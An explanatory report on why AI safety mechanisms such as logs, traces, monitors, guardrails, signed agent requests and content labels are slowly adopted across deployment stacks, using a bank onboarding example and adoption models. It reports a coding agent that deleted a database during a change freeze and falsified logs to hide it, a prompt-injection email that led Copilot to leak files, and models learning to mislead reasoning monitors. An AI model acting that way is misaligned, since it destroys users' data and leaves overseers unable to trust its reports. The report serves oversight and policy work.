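# Barriers to the adoption of new AI safety mechanisms in deployment infrastructure

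## The deployment stack and the safety mechanisms built for it

The deployment stack is the set of software layers that a request passes through from the user's application to the AI model and back. Different companies often run different layers. A safety mechanism is a technical component that records, checks, limits or labels what an AI system does once it is in use. Such mechanisms exist for most layers, but companies leave many of them switched off, and records often do not pass from one company to the next.

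The gap matters more now that companies deploy agents, systems in which a model works through a multi-step task by calling tools (other programs, such as a database search or a payment service). Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In their example, a bank's agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks.

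### One request through the bank's stack

Suppose a bakery owner applies for a business account on a bank's website. The stack described here is plausible, though real deployments merge some layers and skip others.

The form belongs to the **application**, which the bank runs. That makes the bank the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished AI system in its work. Bank staff can see who the applicant is, which employee owns the case and whether the bank eventually opened the account, which nobody further down the stack can see. They can record all of this and hold a case until a person approves it. Following the agent's work in between is harder. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, notes that applications define the task but typically cannot correct a run that has started to go wrong.

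The application passes the case to an **agent framework**, a software library that runs the agent's loop. The framework sends the model a description of the case and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request for the applicant's credit report. The framework runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a recommendation. The bank may operate the framework itself or buy the whole onboarding agent from an integrator, a firm that builds products on someone else's model. Whoever operates the framework can see every tool call, with its arguments and results, and can stop a call before it takes effect. This makes the framework probably the most valuable place in the stack to monitor and control an agent. However, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry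 and civil society, found that current frameworks do not consistently generate the records enterprises need for monitoring.

Many firms place a **gateway** between the framework and their model suppliers, so that all their applications reach every supplier through a single address. *LLMoxie* (2026) describes a system for scientific software development whose gateway combines two open-source packages, LiteLLM and MLflow. The gateway forwards requests to Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud or to models on the institution's own machines, so staff can change supplier without rewriting an application. The bank's platform team, or a vendor it pays, can read every prompt and answer at the gateway, keep one central log, and apply the same filter to all traffic. Tools do not run at the gateway, so the baker's credit report becomes visible there only when the framework includes it in the next prompt.

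The request then arrives at a **cloud platform** such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The platform's operator knows the bank as a paying account but knows little about what the text is for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each request and can trace requests to an authenticated account. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain designated models. A platform can also filter outputs, cap an account's rate of use, or suspend the account.

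An **inference engine** is the software that runs the model on the platform's servers. It loads the model's weights, groups incoming requests and computes the answers. The cloud platform or the model developer usually operates it, but a bank that hosts an open model would operate its own, perhaps with the open-source engine vLLM. The operator can measure computation closely and stop an answer midway. However, Cruz points out that serving software treats each call largely in isolation, so the operator can't tell from this layer that the current call is the ninth step of an onboarding case. Customers also can't see some useful signals inside the engine. For example, many large models activate only some of their internal sub-networks, called experts, for a given input, and the pattern gives a rough indication of the kind of work in progress. The engine generates this pattern on every run, but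 Ansari found that none of the vendors exposes it to customers.

The last layer is the **model**. The model developer, the company that trained it, does most of its safety work on this layer before release, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. A running model keeps no records of its own, but it produces reasoning text and internal activations (the numbers computed inside the network) that anyone with access can inspect. The model's answer then travels back up the stack. If the answer contains a tool request, the framework carries out the request and sends a new prompt down. One bakery application may involve dozens of these round trips.

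Information about purpose is therefore found near the top of the stack, and information about computation near the bottom. Software engineers had the same problem before AI agents existed. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a proposal that became part of Python, gives the example of an operating-system monitor that can report that a program has started listening on port 5678 but may not be able to report which program, or what led up to it.

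### Hooks, logs, traces, monitors and guardrails

Dower's remedy was the audit hook, a point in the software where outside code can observe or stop an action. When a Python program is about to perform one of a list of sensitive operations, such as opening a file or connecting to a network address, Python raises an event with the operation's name and arguments. Any hook that an administrator has attached runs before the operation and can log the event, abort the operation, or shut the program down. In the bank's agent framework, the natural place for a hook is just before a tool call, where it would receive the name of the tool, the applicant's number and the identity of the calling agent.

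A log is a stored record of events. One record from the baker's case might contain the following, with invented values:

| Field | Entry | Layer that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Any |
| Trace number | onboarding-58213 | Application |
| User or agent | Onboarding agent, instance 7f3a, acting for case officer M-204 | Application and agent framework |
| Model version | Supplier's model, August 2026 release | Gateway or cloud platform |
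| Tool called | Credit-report lookup | Agent framework |
| Data accessed | Credit file of applicant 58213, read only | Agent framework |
| Guardrail verdict | Allowed: identity check already complete | Agent framework |
| Outcome | Success, report returned | Agent framework |

The fields largely follow the list in TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for chief information security officers, which also recommends storing the input, the output and the model's reasoning. Those three are the bulkiest items and often the most sensitive, so a bank has cost and privacy reasons to store them selectively. As the right-hand column shows, no layer in the bank's stack can fill in the whole record unless another layer passes information to it.

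A trace uses the trace number in the table to link all the log records of one task, from the user's request to the last action. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for exchanging such data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats each model call as a "span", one timed step within a trace, and still has the status "development". Tracing is harder when agents delegate work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists execution-chain logging as a foundational control. This logging records each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. The framework pairs it with persistent identifiers that can distinguish two copies of the same agent. If the bank runs forty identical onboarding agents, a log entry that names only the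 model will not show which agent misread the baker's passport.

A monitor is a program or model that reads inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal states and flags problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of user interactions, which help a developer find and cut off malicious customers but miss some forms of misuse. Monitors of a model's reasoning text can expose flawed or misleading thinking, though a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead them. Monitors of internal computation can check for deception efficiently, but they are not yet robust or reliable.

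A guardrail is a filter or rule that, unlike a monitor, blocks or changes an input, output or action. At the bank, one guardrail might remove passport numbers from prompts that leave the building, and another might block the "open account" tool until the sanctions check has returned a result. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though the filters require extra computation and remain somewhat vulnerable to attack. The same classifier can serve as a monitor or a guardrail, depending on whether its result goes to a reviewer or directly to the software that carries out the action.

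### Mechanisms that need other firms

The bank can do much of this alone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early catalogue of measures for overseeing agents, observed that deployers already see the inputs and outputs of the systems they run, so they can log activity and monitor it in real time without anyone else's cooperation. An internal log is useful to the bank immediately, even if no competitor or supplier keeps one.

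Other mechanisms are nearly useless to a lone adopter. For example, when the bank's agent requests a credit report, it can attach a cryptographic signature that shows which agent sent the request, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does for its outgoing web requests. The signature protects nobody unless the credit bureau checks it, and the bureau has little reason to build the check until many agents sign. Existing credentials are a weak substitute. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an OAuth token, the kind of credential behind "log in with" buttons, cannot link one agent's activity across different counterparties or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Ansari found that two of the three vendors he examined most closely authenticate tool calls or agent traces within their own services, but that the stronger form, which a third party could verify, is not in use.

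Content labels depend on an even longer chain of devices and programs. When the baker uploads a photograph of her passport, the bank wants to know whether an image generator made it. Content Credentials, which are signed metadata under the C2PA industry standard, can record this for image, video and sound files. The label helps only if the camera or generator attaches it, every program that handles the file preserves it, and the bank's software reads it. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge or remove watermarks and metadata, so a missing label proves little about where a file came from.

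The bank can build only part of a trace on its own, by linking its own records. As Srikumar and Nguyen note, other companies hold the remaining data and do not share it. If the bank's agent and a supplier's agent each behave sensibly but together produce a bad result, the fault may lie where, in the words of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, "no single organisation's controls can reach".

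### Four levels of adoption

Claims that a mechanism "exists" or that companies "have" it can mean very different things, and it helps to separate four levels.

A mechanism is *available* when a firm could use it today without inventing anything. To measure availability, Ansari's survey rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. He found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. He states that his top rating means the technology exists at a major provider, not that it is a complete or tamper-resistant safeguard.

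A mechanism is *switched on* when it runs in a particular deployment. The gap between including a mechanism and switching it on can be wide, as Python's audit hooks show. Every standard copy of Python since version 3.8 has included the hook points. Dower's benchmarks showed no significant slowdown when nothing was attached to them, so an administrator who attaches nothing will notice no difference. Google's platform always logs administrative changes, but customers must enable data access logs separately. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* made capturing prompts and answers optional and required any software that captured them to offer a way to turn this off, partly for privacy.

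A safety mechanism is *acted upon* when its output changes what happens, such as when software blocks a call, a reviewer reopens a case, or an engineer withdraws a permission. This happens almost automatically with guardrails, but logs and monitors depend on someone reading them in time. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A complete log first opened the following week would have helped the investigation but would not have shortened the exposure.

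Finally, a mechanism is *checkable by outsiders* when a customer, auditor or regulator can confirm that it ran and that nobody altered the results. An ordinary internal log fails this test, since the bank could edit it. One way to pass is to run the mechanism in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that produces cryptographic evidence of the code it ran. Google sells such environments for general computing, but Ansari found that none of the four vendors offered them through its model API. More broadly, he judges that the readiness he measured holds when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, so his judgement does not cover a deployer with something to hide.

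The levels are not strictly sequential. For instance, anyone with the right software can check a content label even if no platform acts on it.

### The case for restricting agents instead of watching them

Some critics think monitoring is the wrong approach. They would confine the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the systems it could damage, and allow it only the actions its task requires. The bank's agent might read credit files but have no payment tool and no network connection except to the credit bureau. This would limit the harm it could do, whether or not anyone read its logs.

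This argument is strong because a permission takes effect at the moment of action, needs no reviewer and does not depend on a classifier's accuracy. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) draws the same distinction between structural limits, which hold regardless of how the model behaves, and classifiers, which suit narrower questions about meaning. Cruz adds that once an agent has reached a state it cannot recover from, logging the failure provides insight but does not repair anything.

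Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints can only address failures someone predicted, and that monitoring exists to catch the others. The onboarding agent has to read credit files and recommend decisions to be useful, so it could begin to turn down sound applicants from one district without exceeding its permissions. They also cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email instructing the assistant to pass on a user's sensitive files. The attack relied on reading email and opening files, which an office assistant is supposed to do.

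Dower had reached a related conclusion about Python. Developers had repeatedly tried to sandbox the language and failed each time, because ordinary programs need the same functions an attacker would abuse. He also argued that early prevention tends to push intruders towards methods that are harder to detect. The first point applies directly to AI agents, but the second concerns human attackers who adapt, so it applies to an agent only to the extent that the agent looks for ways around an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues regard sandboxing as an effective way to limit harm but note that it also limits the tasks a system can accomplish, so restriction becomes a greater drawback as firms ask more of their agents.

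The reply is stronger for logs than for monitors, because a monitor also flags only what its designers or its training equipped it to recognise, while investigators can later use a stored record to answer questions nobody had thought of when it was made. Neither side has a good estimate of the share of agent failures that someone could have specified in advance, and that share surely differs between a tool that summarises meetings and one that decides on loans. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* recommends combining checks before an action, detection during and after it, a planned response, and structural limits. Both approaches can use the same hook, since the one that records the baker's credit check could also refuse it. If the framework has no such hook, the bank can do neither at the level of the individual tool call.

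## How far safety mechanisms have spread

Most measurements of adoption cover only the first of the four levels, availability. Outside researchers can read a vendor's documentation but cannot easily see which settings a bank has switched on or whether anyone there reads the logs. Content labels are an exception, because anyone can upload an AI-generated picture and look for the label.

### What agent developers document

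*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) gives the broadest count. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates because they could act with little supervision, were open to the public, and had either a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code, five operate a web browser, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which firms build agents for their own workflows.

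For each agent the researchers filled in 45 fields, 1,350 in total, from public documents, websites and demonstrations as they stood at the end of 2025. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the thirty offered substantive comments. The counts that bear most directly on safety mechanisms are these:

| What public information shows | Agents, out of 30 |
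|---|---|
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Sandboxing or an isolated virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the agent reads) | 7 |
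| No guardrails found | 9 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |

Of the Index's 240 fields on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty. The share of empty fields was 66% for enterprise platforms and 44% for chat applications. An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information, and they ran no tests. Some enterprise vendors may describe their safeguards to customers in private, so the Index probably understates how many safeguards exist.

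The first three rows also measure something narrower than their names suggest. Under traces, for example, the published entry for Claude Code lists the summarised reasoning and to-do list that appear on the user's screen. Under usage monitoring, it notes that users can see how much of the model's context they have used. An agent can therefore appear in the first row without storing a log that an investigator could open a month later. The twelve agents in the third row lack usage statistics, which are different from a monitor that flags problems. For many enterprise platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

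Stop controls are more common, but four products that run autonomously have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms have only crude controls, which stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A bank with forty onboarding agents on such a platform would have to halt all of them to stop one that was misreading passports.

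The Index's most important finding for adoption is that consumer products tend to come with guardrails built in, while platforms for building agents generally leave them to the customer. These platforms, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. Seven of the thirteen enterprise products describe ways for customers to set up guardrails but document no sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze agents need approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run in the background without it. As Staufer and colleagues point out, platform providers cannot foresee every way customers will use their products, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The spread of guardrails on platforms like these depends on each customer's decision, which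 the Index does not cover.

Evidence that outsiders could check is even scarcer. The researchers found third-party testing for only three of the 30 products: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For 25, they found no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model.

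At the end of 2025, ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the thirty agents that signed its web requests. Seven agents published a stable name and address range that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The sample excludes agents for a single domain, agents that companies use only internally, and most products from small developers. These gaps matter for regulated industries, since a specialised onboarding agent like the bank's would not have qualified.

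### What vendors sell

Ansari assessed availability by rating mechanisms instead of products. He gave fifteen of the twenty mechanisms the top rating on a four-point scale. Of the other five, two need two or three years of integration, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is still an academic idea.

The fifteen mechanisms with the top rating include all seven for enforcement, such as output filters, rate limits and tool permissions, and four of the six for monitoring, but only four of the seven for verification. Those four are weaker than their names suggest. For instance, vendors can report the results of a capability test, but none signs them so that a third party could confirm them. The other three verification mechanisms all involve cryptographic or hardware proof of what a model computed. Vendors therefore already sell much of what a bank needs to control its own agent,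 but little that would let a regulator confirm the bank had done so.

A top rating does not measure how many customers use a mechanism, and it can be based on very different products. Sandboxing for tools received a top rating because OpenAI supplies a ready-made isolated environment. The other three vendors mostly publish guidance and leave customers to build the sandbox. Vendors can also withdraw the products behind a rating. OpenAI's platform for running evaluations, which counted towards the rating for capability reports, is due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later.

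Ansari separately assessed how well the mechanisms resist attack by twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and anyone who retrains the model or builds software around it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and only three offered even partial protection. Retraining is a particular weakness because it can remove refusals and other safeguards inside a model, although filters that the platform runs separately may survive.

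These ratings are mostly one person's reading of vendor documentation. To check their reliability, a second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed exactly with Ansari on five. On the other two, signed tool calls and access to reasoning traces, the second rater was one point more cautious. Ansari measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa is 0.74 if each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so that a one-point disagreement on the four-point scale counts one ninth as much as the largest possible one. It is 0.53 if all disagreements count equally.

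Seven items are too few to settle the matter, and Ansari cautions against reading much into the exact figure. If he had accepted the second rater's two scores, the headline count of available mechanisms would have been thirteen instead of fifteen. There could be similar disagreements about the thirteen mechanisms the second rater did not score, though probably not enough to overturn the finding that most of the technology is for sale.

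### Recording work and checking it

A record can also change an outcome without anyone reading it, if software blocks the next step until the record contains the required evidence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* calls this evidence-gated submission. For a coding agent, the software would reject a claim that a bug is fixed until the record showed a successful run of the developer's tests. The bank's guardrail that waits for a sanctions check works the same way.

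The paper's audit checked whether each of twelve agent systems, mostly tools for writing software, had such gates and whether it captured the material a gate would need.

| Feature in public documentation | Systems, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Captures the outputs of tools | 11 |
| Captures changes to files | 9 |
| Keeps a structured log | 7 |
| Captures test runs | 5 |
| Captures screenshots | 4 |
| Requires evidence before accepting work as finished | 2 |

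The two systems with a gate are OSWorld, a benchmark that researchers use to test agents, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Copilot is the only one of the eleven products with a gate, and the quality of that gate depends largely on the tests that the customer's developers have written. Four other products received a "partial" for this feature. Most of the rest collect useful evidence and leave the user to check it.

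Of these studies, this audit comes closest to measuring whether a mechanism's output changes what happens. Like the Index, it scored public documentation, so it could not detect undisclosed features. It also covers only automatic checks, so it would not count a developer who acts on the record by reading every file change before accepting it. Still, eleven systems capture tool outputs and two gate on evidence. That difference is large for such a small sample, and it suggests that recording has spread further than automatic checking.

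The same paper tried to measure what researchers focus on by searching the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. Among the papers whose titles concerned alignment, roughly 58–64% dealt with training and 5–8% with mechanisms that operate during deployment. The paper gives the ratio as between 8:1 and 12:1.

That ratio is a rough estimate, because a title can omit a paper's main contribution, some of the conference pages loaded incompletely, and the ratio varied between conferences and years. It is also weak evidence about adoption, because engineers often publish deployment tools outside these conferences. According to the paper, well-known guardrail systems such as NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard appeared mainly in documentation, demonstrations and technical reports. The count does suggest that fewer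 academics are testing how well such tools work.

### Content labels from generator to screen

Only three of the thirty agents in the Index support marking the media they generate. Such support is more common among image and video generators from the largest companies, whose labels are the best available test of a safety mechanism that several firms must operate together.

A label has to get through four steps. First, the generator writes metadata into the file. For Content Credentials, this is a signed manifest with a field that can mark the content as AI-generated. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, if someone later edits the picture in Photoshop, Adobe's software can add a new manifest containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the old one, so that a quick computation exposes any tampering with the earlier record.

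Second, the metadata has to reach the platform with the file. C2PA's security guidance says the standard can detect tampering but does not protect against someone removing the metadata entirely. Third, the platform's software has to check for the metadata and be able to read the version it finds. Finally, the platform has to show users a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, acknowledged in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

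Provenance data can also be lost after a successful upload. According to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, many social media platforms strip metadata and signatures when they distribute a file. A platform could read the manifest and label the picture correctly, but still remove the manifest from the copy it distributes, so the next platform couldn't read it.

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content did so. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app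 tool but no other AI videos. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

In March 2026, Indicator ran a second audit using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended on the generator, the platform and the device used to upload the file. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry body that maintains metadata standards for news media, then analysed which combinations had failed.

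| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Pattern by generator |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Labelled everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Labelled content from OpenAI and Meta, but missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Labelled some of Meta's, apparently did not read C2PA |

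LinkedIn and Pinterest had the two best scores because each recognised content from two of the three generators, which would produce 67% if Indicator had used the three in equal numbers. Most of the failures on these platforms were therefore consistent mismatches between what the generator's company wrote into its content and what the platform read.

Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA, but Indicator found that it did not appear to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. IPTC explains that Meta used the same vocabulary to declare AI generation but wrote the declaration into ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn did not check. Instagram seemed to read ordinary photo metadata but ignore C2PA. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google writes. IPTC recommends that every generator write the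 declaration in both C2PA and ordinary photo metadata, which would have avoided some of these failures without requiring any change from the platforms.

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, blames a lack of will and believes the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately. The audits partly support him. Three platforms labelled everything from OpenAI, and LinkedIn also handled Google's records, so reading the records was evidently possible. But an outside test cannot show whether a company has decided against the work or just started late. After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI asked companies to identify any real technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

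Both audits tested a fairly easy case. The second used generators from three large companies that have publicly supported labelling, and Indicator itself regards labelling known AI content as comparatively straightforward. People who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no metadata, so the success rate for all AI-generated media on these platforms is probably lower. Companies have applied billions of machine-readable tags, but calculating the share of synthetic files that carry one would also require a count of all such files.

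*Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the technology consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 study by AI Identifiers in which only three of nine major platforms automatically accepted files with C2PA signatures. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation procedures or older publishing systems that removed the metadata. Because the study measured whether platforms accepted signed files rather than whether they showed labels, it does not reveal whether they had improved or slipped since March. The assessment also reports progress in phones, with Samsung's Galaxy S25 and Google's Pixel 10 now signing photographs as they take them.

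Some critics doubt that a provenance label deserves much trust even when it arrives. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check whether a design has the properties its makers claim. Rubinlake reports that the paper found that the current specifications fail to meet their stated security goals, and that it warned that relying on them too early could mislead users and policymakers. Rubinlake also cites a commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a caution against expecting too much security from such systems.

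These are two separate objections. Better specifications could fix a flaw in the protocol, but they could not make a signed record prove that a picture is truthful, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. A valid credential on the baker's passport photograph would help show the bank which device or program produced the file, but not that the passport was real.

### How often deployers use what they have

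None of these studies measures how often deployers switch safety mechanisms on, or how often anyone acts on the results. Data on agent use are easier to find. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A comparable survey on safety would cover whether each firm stores a trace of every run, which guardrails it has enabled, and how many of the last month's alerts a person reviewed.

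Without data on how deployers use a safety mechanism, its availability only sets an upper limit on the share of deployments where it helps prevent harm. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of deployments run on platforms that offer full traces, half of those deployers switch the traces on, and a fifth of that half review them in time to prevent harm. Traces would then help prevent harm in 9% of deployments (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2), while a survey of platform documentation would report 90%. The Index and similar audits can improve the estimate of the first figure, but they don't estimate the other two.

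Incident reports are at best indirect evidence of how far safety mechanisms have spread. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* collected 52 public incidents between March 2016 and January 2026 and judged that a working safety layer, such as a permission check or an output filter, would have fully prevented 40 of them. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes and then produced false logs that hid the deletion. Such cases suggest that the relevant mechanism was missing, switched off or ineffective.

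The surveyed incidents cannot show how common missing guardrails are, because the public rarely hears about guardrails that worked and nobody knows the total number of deployments. The judgement that guardrails would have prevented these incidents is also hypothetical, and it comes from a paper that argues for more of them. The paper presents the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern and does not claim causal proof for each incident.

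Cloud platforms and deployers should be able to supply better figures. A platform stores its customers' settings, so it could count how many have enabled an optional log or filter and publish the share without naming anyone. Review rates would have to come from deployers, whose case-management software may already record when an alert arrived and when someone closed it. Platform counts would still miss banks that run open models on their own servers, and a closed alert does not prove that anyone investigated it.

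## Why each firm waits: costs, benefits and the tipping point

A firm can have good reason to leave a safety mechanism switched off even if it believes that all firms would be better off using it. Early adopters of some mechanisms gain little until more firms join them, and for other mechanisms, one firm pays while another benefits. The closest precedents come from internet security, where engineers have spent decades trying to add protection to networks that already worked without it.

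### The adoption model

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models a firm's decision to adopt a technology as a comparison of cost and benefit. A firm adopts when b(x), the benefit it gets from adopting when a share x of potential users has adopted, is greater than its cost, c. The cost stays the same, while the benefit grows or stays level as more firms adopt. In the model, each firm can see what the others have done, can adopt immediately, and loses nothing by waiting. Ozment and Schechter consider immediate adoption realistic when a service provider offers the technology "at the flip of a switch", as with many of the optional guardrails and logs on AI platforms.

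They chose a benefit curve on which early adopters add the most value and later ones add progressively less:

b(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each firm once everyone has adopted. Ozment and Schechter drew the curve without working through numbers, so the values below are invented for illustration and use arbitrary units. If M is 3, Q is about 19.1.

| Share already adopted (x) | Benefit b(x) | Gain or loss if c = 2 | Gain or loss if c = 1 |
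|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 9% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.57 | −0.43 | +0.57 |
| 33.5% | 2.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 50% | 2.36 | +0.36 | +1.36 |
| 100% | 3.00 | +1.00 | +2.00 |

The tipping point is the share of firms that must already have adopted before the next firm gains by adopting without outside pressure. It is 33.5% at a cost of 2 and 9% at a cost of 1. Below the tipping point, each firm does better by waiting, even though every firm would be better off if they all adopted together. Halving the cost lowers the tipping point by almost three-quarters, but the first firm to adopt still loses.

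The tipping points depend heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. Under Metcalfe's law, an older rule of thumb in which every new member adds the same value, the benefit would be roughly 3x. With the same costs and the same benefit from full adoption, the tipping points would be 67% and 33%. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would help than for predicting when a particular mechanism will reach its tipping point.

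Firms also differ in their costs, and a small difference can decide how far adoption spreads. In an illustrative market of ten equal-sized firms, one has a cost of 1, one has 1.5, one has 1.8, and the other seven have 2. The firm with the lowest cost adopts first, because an adoption share of one in ten gives it a benefit of 1.07. The second firm would then get 1.57, so it joins. The third would get 1.91 and joins too, and the remaining seven follow. If the second firm's cost were 1.6 instead of 1.5, adoption would stop at one firm.

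Economists disagree about how often firms get stuck in this way. Ozment and Schechter discuss a rival model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which firms act on what they expect others to do. If the firms are alike and know each other's payoffs, they always switch to the better standard, so any failure to switch comes from incomplete information. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that network effects are common but seldom lead to market failure, since firms can negotiate or governments can step in. The optimistic view is harder to apply to AI safety mechanisms because firms know so little about each other. A bank can't easily find out which of its counterparties check signatures or pass on traces, let alone what they expect to gain.

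### The extra cost of rejecting unsigned agents

Authentication mechanisms, such as signed agent requests, face an additional cost. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs part of each request, such as the site's name, with a matching private key and attaches the address of the public keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and stores the keys for later requests.

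A valid signature shows that someone with one of those keys signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The main obstacle to adoption is deciding how to treat unsigned requests. If every honest agent signed, a site could treat unsigned requests as suspect. But while only some sign, an unsigned request might come from an impostor or from an honest agent whose developer hasn't adopted the standard. Ozment and Schechter identified this as a general problem with authentication. A receiver loses the main benefit of checking if it accepts unsigned messages, but rejecting them blocks everyone who hasn't adopted.

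To put this into the illustration, suppose checking signatures costs a site 1, and rejecting unsigned agents costs it a further 2(1 − x) in lost visitors. The loss is 2 when no agents sign and falls to zero when they all do. The site adopts when

ln(1 + 19.1x) > 1 + 2(1 − x)

The loss of visitors raises the tipping point from 9% to about 41%. Doubling the loss to 4(1 − x) would raise the tipping point to about 61%.

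A shop that turns away unsigned agents probably loses more sales than it would have a year earlier. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, though percentages like this can reflect a small starting point. More agent traffic also makes it more valuable to tell agents apart, so the net effect on the tipping point could go either way.

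Meunier and Major leave both signing and checking optional. They write that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and they expect sites to keep their existing bot management during the rollout. This keeps sites from losing visitors but gives agents little reason to sign. Sites could instead reward signatures, for example by showing signed agents fewer tests designed to exclude bots. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and delivers websites, describes a version of this approach in *The age of agents*. Its verified bots programme accepts signatures as one way for a bot to authenticate itself.

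Ozment and Schechter proposed another solution, a secure public directory in which adopters declare that they always authenticate themselves. A receiver could then reject unsigned messages that claim to come from a listed adopter and still accept unsigned messages from everyone else. In the illustration, the 2(1 − x) term disappears and the tipping point returns to 9%.

This solution suits email better than it suits agents. A forged email has to name a sender, so the receiver can look up that sender's declaration. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser gives no name to look up. A directory would help a website catch a scraper pretending to be ChatGPT's agent, but not an agent pretending to be a person.

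Some developers have reasons to prefer that disguise. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about a quarter of the reputable news websites it tested appeared to block ClaudeBot, Anthropic's declared crawler. It also notes that such blocking is all-or-nothing and can stop legitimate activities by the same company, such as indexing pages for search. A crawler differs from an agent that shops for a user, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages that carry advertising on new domains.

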